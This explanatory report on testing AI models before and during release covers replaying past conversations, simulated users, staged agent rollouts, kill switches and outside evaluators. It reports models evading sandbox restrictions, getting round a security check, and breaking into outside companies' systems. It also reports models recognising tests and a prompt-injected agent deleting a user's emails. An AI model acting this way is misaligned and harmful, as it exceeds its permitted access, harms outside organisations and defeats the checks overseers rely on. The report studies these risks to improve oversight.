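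Replay's most favourable result was in predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common from one model to the next. In the categories that the difficult prompts also covered, there were 13 cases in which a behaviour's frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92 per cent), and the difficult prompts did so in seven (54 per cent).

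That gap is less impressive given that three of the six misses by the difficult prompts concerned extremism, where those prompts had produced no bad answers from any model and so predicted no change. Without these cases, replay was right on nine out of ten changes and the difficult prompts on seven. Across all 27 changes, including small ones, replay was right on 20 and the difficult prompts on 16.

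A developer also can't know before release which rates will change by a factor of at least 1.5, so it needs to know how far to trust a forecast of a large change. Eight of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 differed from the previous model's measured rate by at least that factor, and only five of these had the direction right. Williams and colleagues used a better comparison for their own count. They replayed conversations with both the old and the new model so that some errors in the replay cancelled out, and developers should do the same.

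Overall, replay was no better than assuming that nothing would change. It was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. Most rates had changed little, so the old rate was already a close estimate for them. Replay was more accurate for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, and for three of the other nine.

The forecasts in the main analysis were also not all made before release. The researchers registered their first set on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. They then improved the software and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they corrected two errors in the comparison figures, and both corrections made replay look worse. In the final analysis, replay beat the difficult prompts by a barely significant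 margin (p = 0.047), but the researchers don't count this as a confirmed result. The March forecasts had not beaten the difficult prompts significantly (p = 0.13).

The automated search for new misbehaviour would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. Calculator hacking was the only new type of misbehaviour the researchers knew of across these releases, and it was fairly common, so this one success is weak evidence that the search would find rarer or subtler behaviour.

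Accurate forecasts also don't prove that the graders are right. The same grader produces both the forecast and the later measurement, so if it wrongly flags one answer in 1,000, both figures will include that error and still agree. OpenAI's graders must have much lower false-alarm rates than that for most of these behaviours, since the measured rate for self-harm was only 3.7 in 100,000. But false alarms could still make up a large part of such a low rate.

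### Whether the model can tell

OpenAI acknowledges that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced alignment test results. Replay should reduce this problem because the prompts come from real users. To check, Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked whether each came from real use or a test. It labelled 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of replayed ones as tests. For conventional tests, the figure was 98.9 to 100 per cent. Many of these were easy to recognise because they looked like exam questions or included a request for a file called "solution.py".

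The researchers also searched the model's reasoning for signs that it was thinking about how its work would be judged. Such signs appeared in 0.12 per cent of real conversations, but in 62 to 76 per cent of samples from alignment tests. On every measure, the rate in replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones.

Replay is therefore more likely than a conventional test to expose a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. However, GPT-5.2 was answering in its own earlier conversations. Before a release, the new model has to continue another model's conversation, and it might detect that the earlier answers aren't in its own style.

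Results from *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), which asked 12 models to tell tests from real use, suggest that this could matter. Given one of each, the models would rate the test as more test-like about 76 to 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The ratings also depended on which model had written the answers, and every judging model rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use. Regenerating the final message, or up to nine messages, did not remove this effect. The study measured what models can recognise when asked, and did not test whether they behave differently as a result.

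A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model called Beam says it suspects a test during safety tests and during real use. The rates were similar, except in tests that tried to break its safeguards. The report warns that when a model doesn't mention being tested, this is not evidence that it is unaware of the test.

### Replaying work with tools

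Replay is much harder when a model uses tools. The files and websites in the original conversation may have changed, and giving an untested model access to the real ones could cause the damage the developer wants to predict. Williams and colleagues replayed about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, using another model to simulate the tools' responses. The simulating model could consult the original session, read-only network services, a copy of the code from that time and past responses from the same tools.

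They then showed GPT-5.4 a real continuation and a simulated one and asked which was real. It mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6 per cent of the time when the simulator had none of this help, and 49.5 per cent when it had all of it, which is close to chance. OpenAI has since used the method on GPT-6 Astra. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, the model produced about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol in more than 54,000 replayed coding tasks.

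### Public conversations and outside audits

Outside auditors rarely have access to a developer's private conversations, but anyone can replay WildChat, whose users agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT. To test how much auditors could learn this way, OpenAI researchers replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three recent models and compared the results with real use. The WildChat estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In 63.9 per cent of comparisons between two models, the WildChat replays correctly predicted which would misbehave less.

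Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the analysis to two older models and found that errors were about 37 times larger in six categories related to work with tools than in the other categories. WildChat is a poor source for such tasks. Around two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3 per cent consisted of a single greeting.

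Auditors also usually can't see a model's private reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid this reasoning from the grader, the average error for misaligned conduct rose only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0, but the error for answers that concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the answers. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated alignment test, the two rankings were nearly identical. The researchers acknowledge that the agreement may reflect general quality rather than serious misalignment, and that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Using a different judge barely changed the ranking, but that judge was also an OpenAI model.

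No outside group appears to have published a full replication of deployment simulation. The closest independent check is by Li and colleagues, two of whom are at the UK AI Security Institute, but it covers only whether models can recognise replayed conversations. An outsider can replay WildChat with a new model, but only the developer can compare the forecast with private use after release. OpenAI published several results unfavourable to its method, which makes the rest more credible, but an auditor with access to the records should still repeat the comparison.

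### Simulated customers

A developer without suitable past conversations can have a language model play the user. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank Nubank did this for customer-service agents in Brazil. Simulated customers talked to each version of an agent about problems such as a missing card, and a simulator generated the responses of the bank's systems.

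Alcobaça and colleagues took four versions already in use and compared failure scores from 250 simulated conversations per version with scores from 1,000 real ones. The simulated scores ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the other two. The correlation was 0.74, which is weak evidence with only four versions, because unrelated scores would produce a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about a quarter of the time.

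The simulated customers also wrote far more than real ones. Real customers used 50 words or fewer in 89 per cent of conversations, while simulated customers did so in only 22 per cent. An agent that handles detailed explanations well may struggle with a customer who sends a one-word message such as "card?".

The simulation was still useful for deciding what to test next. Nubank tried 29 configurations in more than 16,000 simulated conversations and picked a promising model. That model failed to look up information properly in 35.2 per cent of conversations, compared with 2.4 per cent for the existing model, so the bank worked on the fault before any customer used the model. In the live A/B test, the share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a person rose by 8.8 percentage points, and satisfaction did not change significantly. Nubank ran the study on its own product, with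 co-authors from the company that makes the simulator.

### What replay misses

For OpenAI's chat forecasts, Williams and colleagues excluded temporary chats, business accounts, developers' own applications, conversations with attached files and users who don't share data for model improvement. Someone who wants to discuss a suicide attempt may well choose a temporary chat, so the forecasts could leave out some of the people at greatest risk.

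A replay also contains only one new answer. If a chatbot gradually persuades someone that their family is plotting against them, the harm may come from 30 answers that each look only slightly too agreeable. OpenAI reports that simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve its forecasts in early experiments, but those experiments concerned the rates it already tracked, and its graders label only the last answer.

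Past conversations can't include uses that a new model makes possible. Once a chatbot can book flights, people will ask it to change and cancel them, and few old conversations will contain such requests. Even without a new feature, how often a model behaves in a given way can change a lot. For a typical behaviour, the rate varied more over the weeks in which people used a single model than between that model and the next, although changes to the model's instructions may explain some of this.

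OpenAI doesn't expect to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. By the rule of three, even 200,000 replays without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 67,000, at 95% confidence.

The method also depends on models continuing to reveal their reasoning. OpenAI counts an invented fact, for example, only if the reasoning indicates that the model knew the information was false. Suppose a model knowingly invents facts in 300 of 100,000 answers, and its reasoning reveals this 80 per cent of the time. The method would count 240 cases. If its successor invented facts just as often but its reasoning revealed this only 40 per cent of the time, the count would fall to 120, and the new model would seem to invent facts half as often.

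OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, so serious warnings on coding tasks could have fallen partly because the graders missed misbehaviour. Tomek Korbak, who helped develop deployment simulation, told Transformer that he was "deeply worried" by the trend.

### When replay can replace exposing users

Replay can replace a live test when the failure is known and reasonably common, a grader can recognise it in a single answer, and people will use the new model much as they used the old one. Flattery in ordinary chats meets these conditions. Before the GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI could have run the old and new versions on a few thousand past conversations and had graders compare the answers for flattery. If the new version had flattered users much more often, OpenAI could have rejected it without releasing it to any users.

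Replay is more useful when it finds a failure than when it finds none. If a model gives dangerous advice in a realistic conversation, the developer can confirm the failure by reading the answer and fix it before release. If replay finds nothing, the developer still needs expert tests for rare and severe failures.

Only live use can show how people respond to the new model over weeks or months, what they do with a new feature, and whether the forecasts were correct. It may also be the only way to discover how an agent behaves during long tasks with real tools. OpenAI, for example, found new failures during limited use by its own staff. A developer that has already replayed old conversations can design the live test around these questions and expose far fewer people to the model than it would need to measure common failures from scratch.

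## Widening access in stages and stopping when the model can act

A user can ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but an agent, a model that uses tools to carry out a task, may have sent an email or deleted files before anyone reads what it did. A developer testing an agent on real work therefore has to limit what the agent may do at each stage and decide in advance what would end the test.

### What changes when a model can act

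Users see every answer in a chat, but someone who leaves an agent working overnight may see only its final report. Small risks also add up over long tasks. Suppose an agent takes an unwanted action once in 10,000 steps, with each step independent of the others. A ten-step task would go wrong about 0.1 per cent of the time, but a 2,000-step task would go wrong about 18 per cent of the time. The real figure for long tasks could be higher, because an agent that is blocked may keep looking for a way round the obstacle.

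An agent that browses the web reads text written by strangers, some of whom are hostile. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or document and hopes the agent will follow them. In one of Anthropic's tests, a malicious email claimed that messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and the agent deleted the user's emails without asking.

Rolling back the GPT-4o update restored ChatGPT's old behaviour, but withdrawing an agent doesn't undo its emails, purchases or deletions. Some of these actions affect people who never agreed to the test.

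### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI built a general-purpose model to work on its own for very long periods, and in 2026 the model disproved a conjecture in geometry. The model's failures during limited staff use led the company to pause access and write new tests. OpenAI described two of these failures in July 2026.

In one case, staff had told the model to post its results only on an internal channel. It was working on a public benchmark whose instructions were to publish results, and it did so despite restrictions meant to block its access to outside systems. Earlier models had given up at that point. OpenAI quickly closed the public entry, but competitors had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cite it. The leak seems to have done little harm, but OpenAI could not undo it.

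In the other incident, the model tried to obtain other entrants' private solutions and got round a security check that had blocked it. It openly explained that it was doing this. Many safeguards approve or block one action at a time, so they don't help much when each step looks acceptable and only the sequence is wrong.

During the pause, OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained this one to remember them better. It also built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session and alert the user. The user can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

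Before restoring access, OpenAI reran a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI published no counts and safeguards designed around particular incidents should do well on those incidents. In one missed case, the model issued a command to stop every program it had permission to stop on the machine, but the command timed out. Developers should grade incidents by their potential harm as well as their actual harm.

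OpenAI also reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access. Without the number of tasks, nobody outside the company can use that report to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate.

### Tests that reached outside systems

Between July and September 2026, four developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during testing. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the incidents. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations. Meta's Muse model broke into another company after gaining internet access, which Meta blamed on a misconfigured test. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May during a test of its hacking abilities.

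None of these was a public beta. The developers were testing what their models could do to a computer system, and real companies became the targets. Expert testing is safer than live use only if the test environment is isolated, so developers should have specialists try to break out of it before any agent runs inside.

The developers were also slow to learn or disclose what had happened. Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own, about a week before OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible. Google disclosed its incident four months later, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. A developer that tests agents should record every connection they make to outside systems, and publish a contact address that someone checks at night and on weekends.

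Detecting a problem helps only if someone acts on it. In September 2026, an OpenAI research model in training reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its internet restrictions. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, the monitoring system detected the connection and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. But the run didn't stop automatically as expected, and staff were confused about whether it should have. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. An agent that acts every five seconds would take about 1,800 actions in that time.

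OpenAI has since built a central system for stopping research work. Before a model produces any output, the software running it checks whether the job still has permission to continue. OpenAI's *Control Room* gives a maximum delay of 35 seconds between an order to stop and the end of the model's output, and the system is designed to block output if it fails. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that OpenAI hasn't published independent test results or figures on how often it uses the system. The 35 seconds begin only once a person or a monitor has ordered the stop, so the system wouldn't help staff decide whether to give the order.

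### Claude for Chrome

Anthropic took a more conventional approach to Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets its model click, type and move between pages in a user's browser. In August 2025, Anthropic began a pilot with 1,000 Max plan subscribers. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* asked for testers who were comfortable with Claude acting for them and whose computers weren't used for anything safety-critical. Anthropic blocked some kinds of sites, including financial services, and users chose which others Claude could visit. By default, Claude also had to ask before it bought or published anything or shared personal data.

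The table gives the share of prompt injection attacks that succeeded in Anthropic's own tests at each stage.

| Stage | Who had access | Test | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | 123 cases covering 29 scenarios | 23.6% without the new safeguards, 11.2% with them |
| November 2025 | All Max subscribers | An automated attacker with 100 attempts in each setting | 10.7% for Sonnet 4 with the old safeguards, 1.4% for Opus 4.5 with improved ones |
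| General release, 2026 | All paying subscribers | Stronger attacks from professional red teamers | 16.7% for Opus 4.5 with the November 2025 safeguards, 0 to 0.3% for four newer models with current ones |

On a smaller set of four browser-specific attack types, the August safeguards reduced the success rate from 35.7 per cent to zero. The programmer Willison (2025) called the main result of 11.2 per cent "still a catastrophic failure rate". Anthropic acknowledged in November that even a 1 per cent success rate was a meaningful risk.

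The three stages used different tests, so their figures aren't directly comparable. With the safeguards of November 2025, only 1.4 per cent of one set of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5, but stronger attacks later succeeded 16.7 per cent of the time. A low success rate applies only to the attacks tested, and real attackers will invent others. Anthropic retired its original test once no attack in it succeeded against the company's newest models.

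Anthropic ran a pilot mainly because internal tests can't reproduce the sites people visit, the requests they make or the forms that attacks take in practice. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that the company now trains Claude against a growing library of attacks gathered from automated attackers, outside red teamers and monitoring of real use. It doesn't break these down by source or report whether any attack on a pilot user succeeded, so outsiders can't tell how much the pilot added.

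A pilot with a thousand users couldn't have measured the attack success rate. If one user in 100 met an attack each month, there would be about ten attacks a month, and at a success rate of 11.2 per cent, roughly one would succeed. Those numbers are enough to reveal a new kind of attack but far too small to estimate a rate, which is why Anthropic also needed its red teamers.

A developer shouldn't widen access just because the failure rate has fallen. Under the same assumption, if a million people used the agent and 1.4 per cent of attacks succeeded, there would be about 140 successful attacks a month. That is more than 100 times as many as in the pilot, even though the success rate would be an eighth of what it was then.

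At general release, Anthropic also let Claude act without asking for approval each time, with a classifier checking each action against the user's request. Anthropic was right to test the agent again with the classifier running, because the pilot had covered an agent with tighter limits.

### A sample release plan

In a staged release, the developer widens access in steps and decides at each one whether to continue, pause or withdraw. The plan below uses invented numbers for an invented office agent that reads email, edits shared files and books travel.

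| | Staff | Volunteers | Wider preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 50 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Tasks before a decision | 5,000 | 30,000 | 600,000 |
| Entry conditions | No severe failure in 20,000 simulated tasks, and specialists can't break out of the test environment | Agent passes the staff stage, and under 1% of expert prompt injections succeed | Agent passes the volunteer stage, and passes the expert tests again without user approvals |
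| Permitted actions | Read and draft | Send and edit, if the user approves each action | Act alone, but ask before paying, deleting or writing to strangers |
| Monitoring | Automated monitor on every task, and people read every log | Automated monitor on every task, and people read all alerts and 2,000 random logs | Automated monitor on every task, and people read all alerts and 5,000 random logs |
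| Minor failures allowed | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Claim if the agent passes | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks | Fewer than 1 in 5,000 tasks | Fewer than 1 in 50,000 tasks |

A minor failure is an unauthorised action that the user can easily reverse. A severe failure harms an outsider, can't be reversed or bypasses a safety control. A single suspected severe failure pauses the agent for everyone while staff investigate. If they confirm it, the agent goes back to the simulated tasks.

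The limits on minor failures come from the same reasoning as the rule of three. If the true rate in the staff stage were 1 in 1,000, there would be five failures on average in 5,000 tasks. The chance of seeing one or none would be:

e^(−5) × (1 + 5) ≈ 0.04

A developer that sees at most one failure can therefore claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. This assumes that the monitoring catches every failure and that the tasks are independent. The second assumption is optimistic when only 50 people supply the tasks.

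Strict limits also sometimes hold back good agents. An agent with a true rate of 1 in 5,000 is five times better than the staff stage requires, but it would still exceed the limit about 26 per cent of the time. The developer can then fix whatever it found and restart the count from zero. The developer shouldn't extend the stage until the figures look good or move on early after a quiet first week, but it can always stop early because of harm.

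An agent that passes every stage could still fail severely. If nobody finds a severe failure in the preview's 600,000 tasks, the upper bound on the severe failure rate is 1 in 200,000. At ten million tasks a day after general release, a rate at that bound would mean 50 severe failures a day. The developer should therefore keep the monitoring in place and continue to require approval for the most dangerous actions.

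The plan has to name who can stop the test. The monitor should be able to pause a single session. Any safety engineer on duty, and an outside reviewer, should be able to stop the agent for everyone without asking permission. Restarting should require written approval from someone who isn't responsible for usage or revenue. To avoid the confusion OpenAI had in September, an alert should stop the run by default, and a reviewer who wants it to continue should have to record why.

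The developer needs to rehearse withdrawing the agent before the first user joins. Withdrawal involves cancelling the agent's access to accounts, restoring the previous version, using the logs to undo whatever actions can be reversed, and telling everyone affected, including people outside the beta. The developer also has to choose safe stopping points, because an agent that stops after cancelling one flight and before booking the next could leave someone stranded.

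Monitoring on this scale takes a lot of computing power. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring of its own research uses roughly 20 per cent as much as the work it monitors. A developer that doesn't have the computing power to monitor an agent properly should give it to fewer people.

### Pauses and outside evaluators in late 2026

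Developers held back some models in the autumn of 2026, including GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had to weigh that model's greater persistence against unauthorised behaviour, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). The company had also paused training of its most advanced models, and resumed it on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

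Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* attributes the pause to safeguards that weren't yet strong enough to prevent misuse. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making later models more capable.

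These pauses were limited. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) notes that neither company had announced a general halt, although staff at both had said some unreleased models might never reach the public.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see when training begins, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. It accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something, because the company disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. But investors could not tell from the prospectus whether the delay was long enough.

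Outside evaluators working inside a company could check this. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, began a pilot at OpenAI in November. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says a team of six will spend four months examining training, evaluations and internal use.

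At Anthropic, the evaluation group METR has laptops, office space and access to internal tools. It can publish its findings without the company's approval, although Anthropic may ask it to remove specific information such as sensitive customer data, according to Elbadil's *أنثروبيك تمنح باحثي METR صلاحيات موظفين لتقييم نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

Neither arrangement was easy to reach. As recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this wasn't true of all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over whole reports. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) praises OpenAI's choice of four evaluators but argues that they have less than the employee-level access Sam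 Altman had promised.

An evaluator with access and the right to publish still lacks the power to stop a release. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed giving that power to a regulator. His proposal would also require companies to assess a model's risks before their own staff use it. Until such a law exists, a developer can sign a contract that lets an outside reviewer halt a test.

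### The argument over iterative deployment

OpenAI releases models gradually and learns from each one, a practice it calls iterative deployment. Its main argument is that "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", so a developer has to combine tests with limited use, close monitoring and the ability to stop. Failures that appear early should also be smaller, because fewer people are using the model and it is less capable. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes OpenAI as adding that if AI improves continuously, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. Gradual release also gives society time to adapt.

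In The Hill's *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*, the philosopher Moti Mizrahi argues that releasing a product with known safety problems, however gradually, does nothing to fix them. Drug companies have to test on informed volunteers and establish that a drug is safe before they sell it, and he wants the same burden of proof for AI. He wrote in 2023, and OpenAI's long-running model is now a fair answer to his first point, since OpenAI used the failures to improve the model and its safeguards. His comparison with medicine is harder to answer. Drug trials are a staged release too, but the patients know they are in a trial and the company can't approve its own drug. A developer that copied only the gradual increase in numbers would leave out both protections.

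Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment for current models, but only if developers use it partly to work out when to stop. He doubts that progress is always continuous. A new model might be the first on which existing safeguards fail, and its abilities might make that failure far more dangerous than earlier ones. Experience with weaker models would then be falsely reassuring. The long-running model supports his doubt, because earlier models hadn't prepared OpenAI for its persistence. It also supports releasing models in stages, because the company discovered that persistence while only staff had access. Mowshowitz also argues that developers can responsibly be bolder with closed deployment than with open, because they have better options if something goes wrong.

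Commercial pressure is a further objection, which developers largely concede. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warns of a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him describing a six-week delay as "very substantial" when the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The pauses of 2026 are decent evidence that companies will sometimes accept such delays, but not that a company would do so whenever its own test results warranted it. Publishing the stopping rules before a test begins would help, because outsiders could then see if the developer relaxed them.

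The argument that early failures are smaller doesn't apply to irreversible harms. A smaller test exposes fewer people, but if an agent publishes one tester's medical records, the small size of the test doesn't help that person. The best solution is to order the stages by how much damage the agent can do as well as by how many people use it, and to leave irreversible actions until last. Some actions may never be ready for public testing. If simulated tests can't establish that an agent is safe enough to control a hospital's equipment, the developer shouldn't test it on patients.
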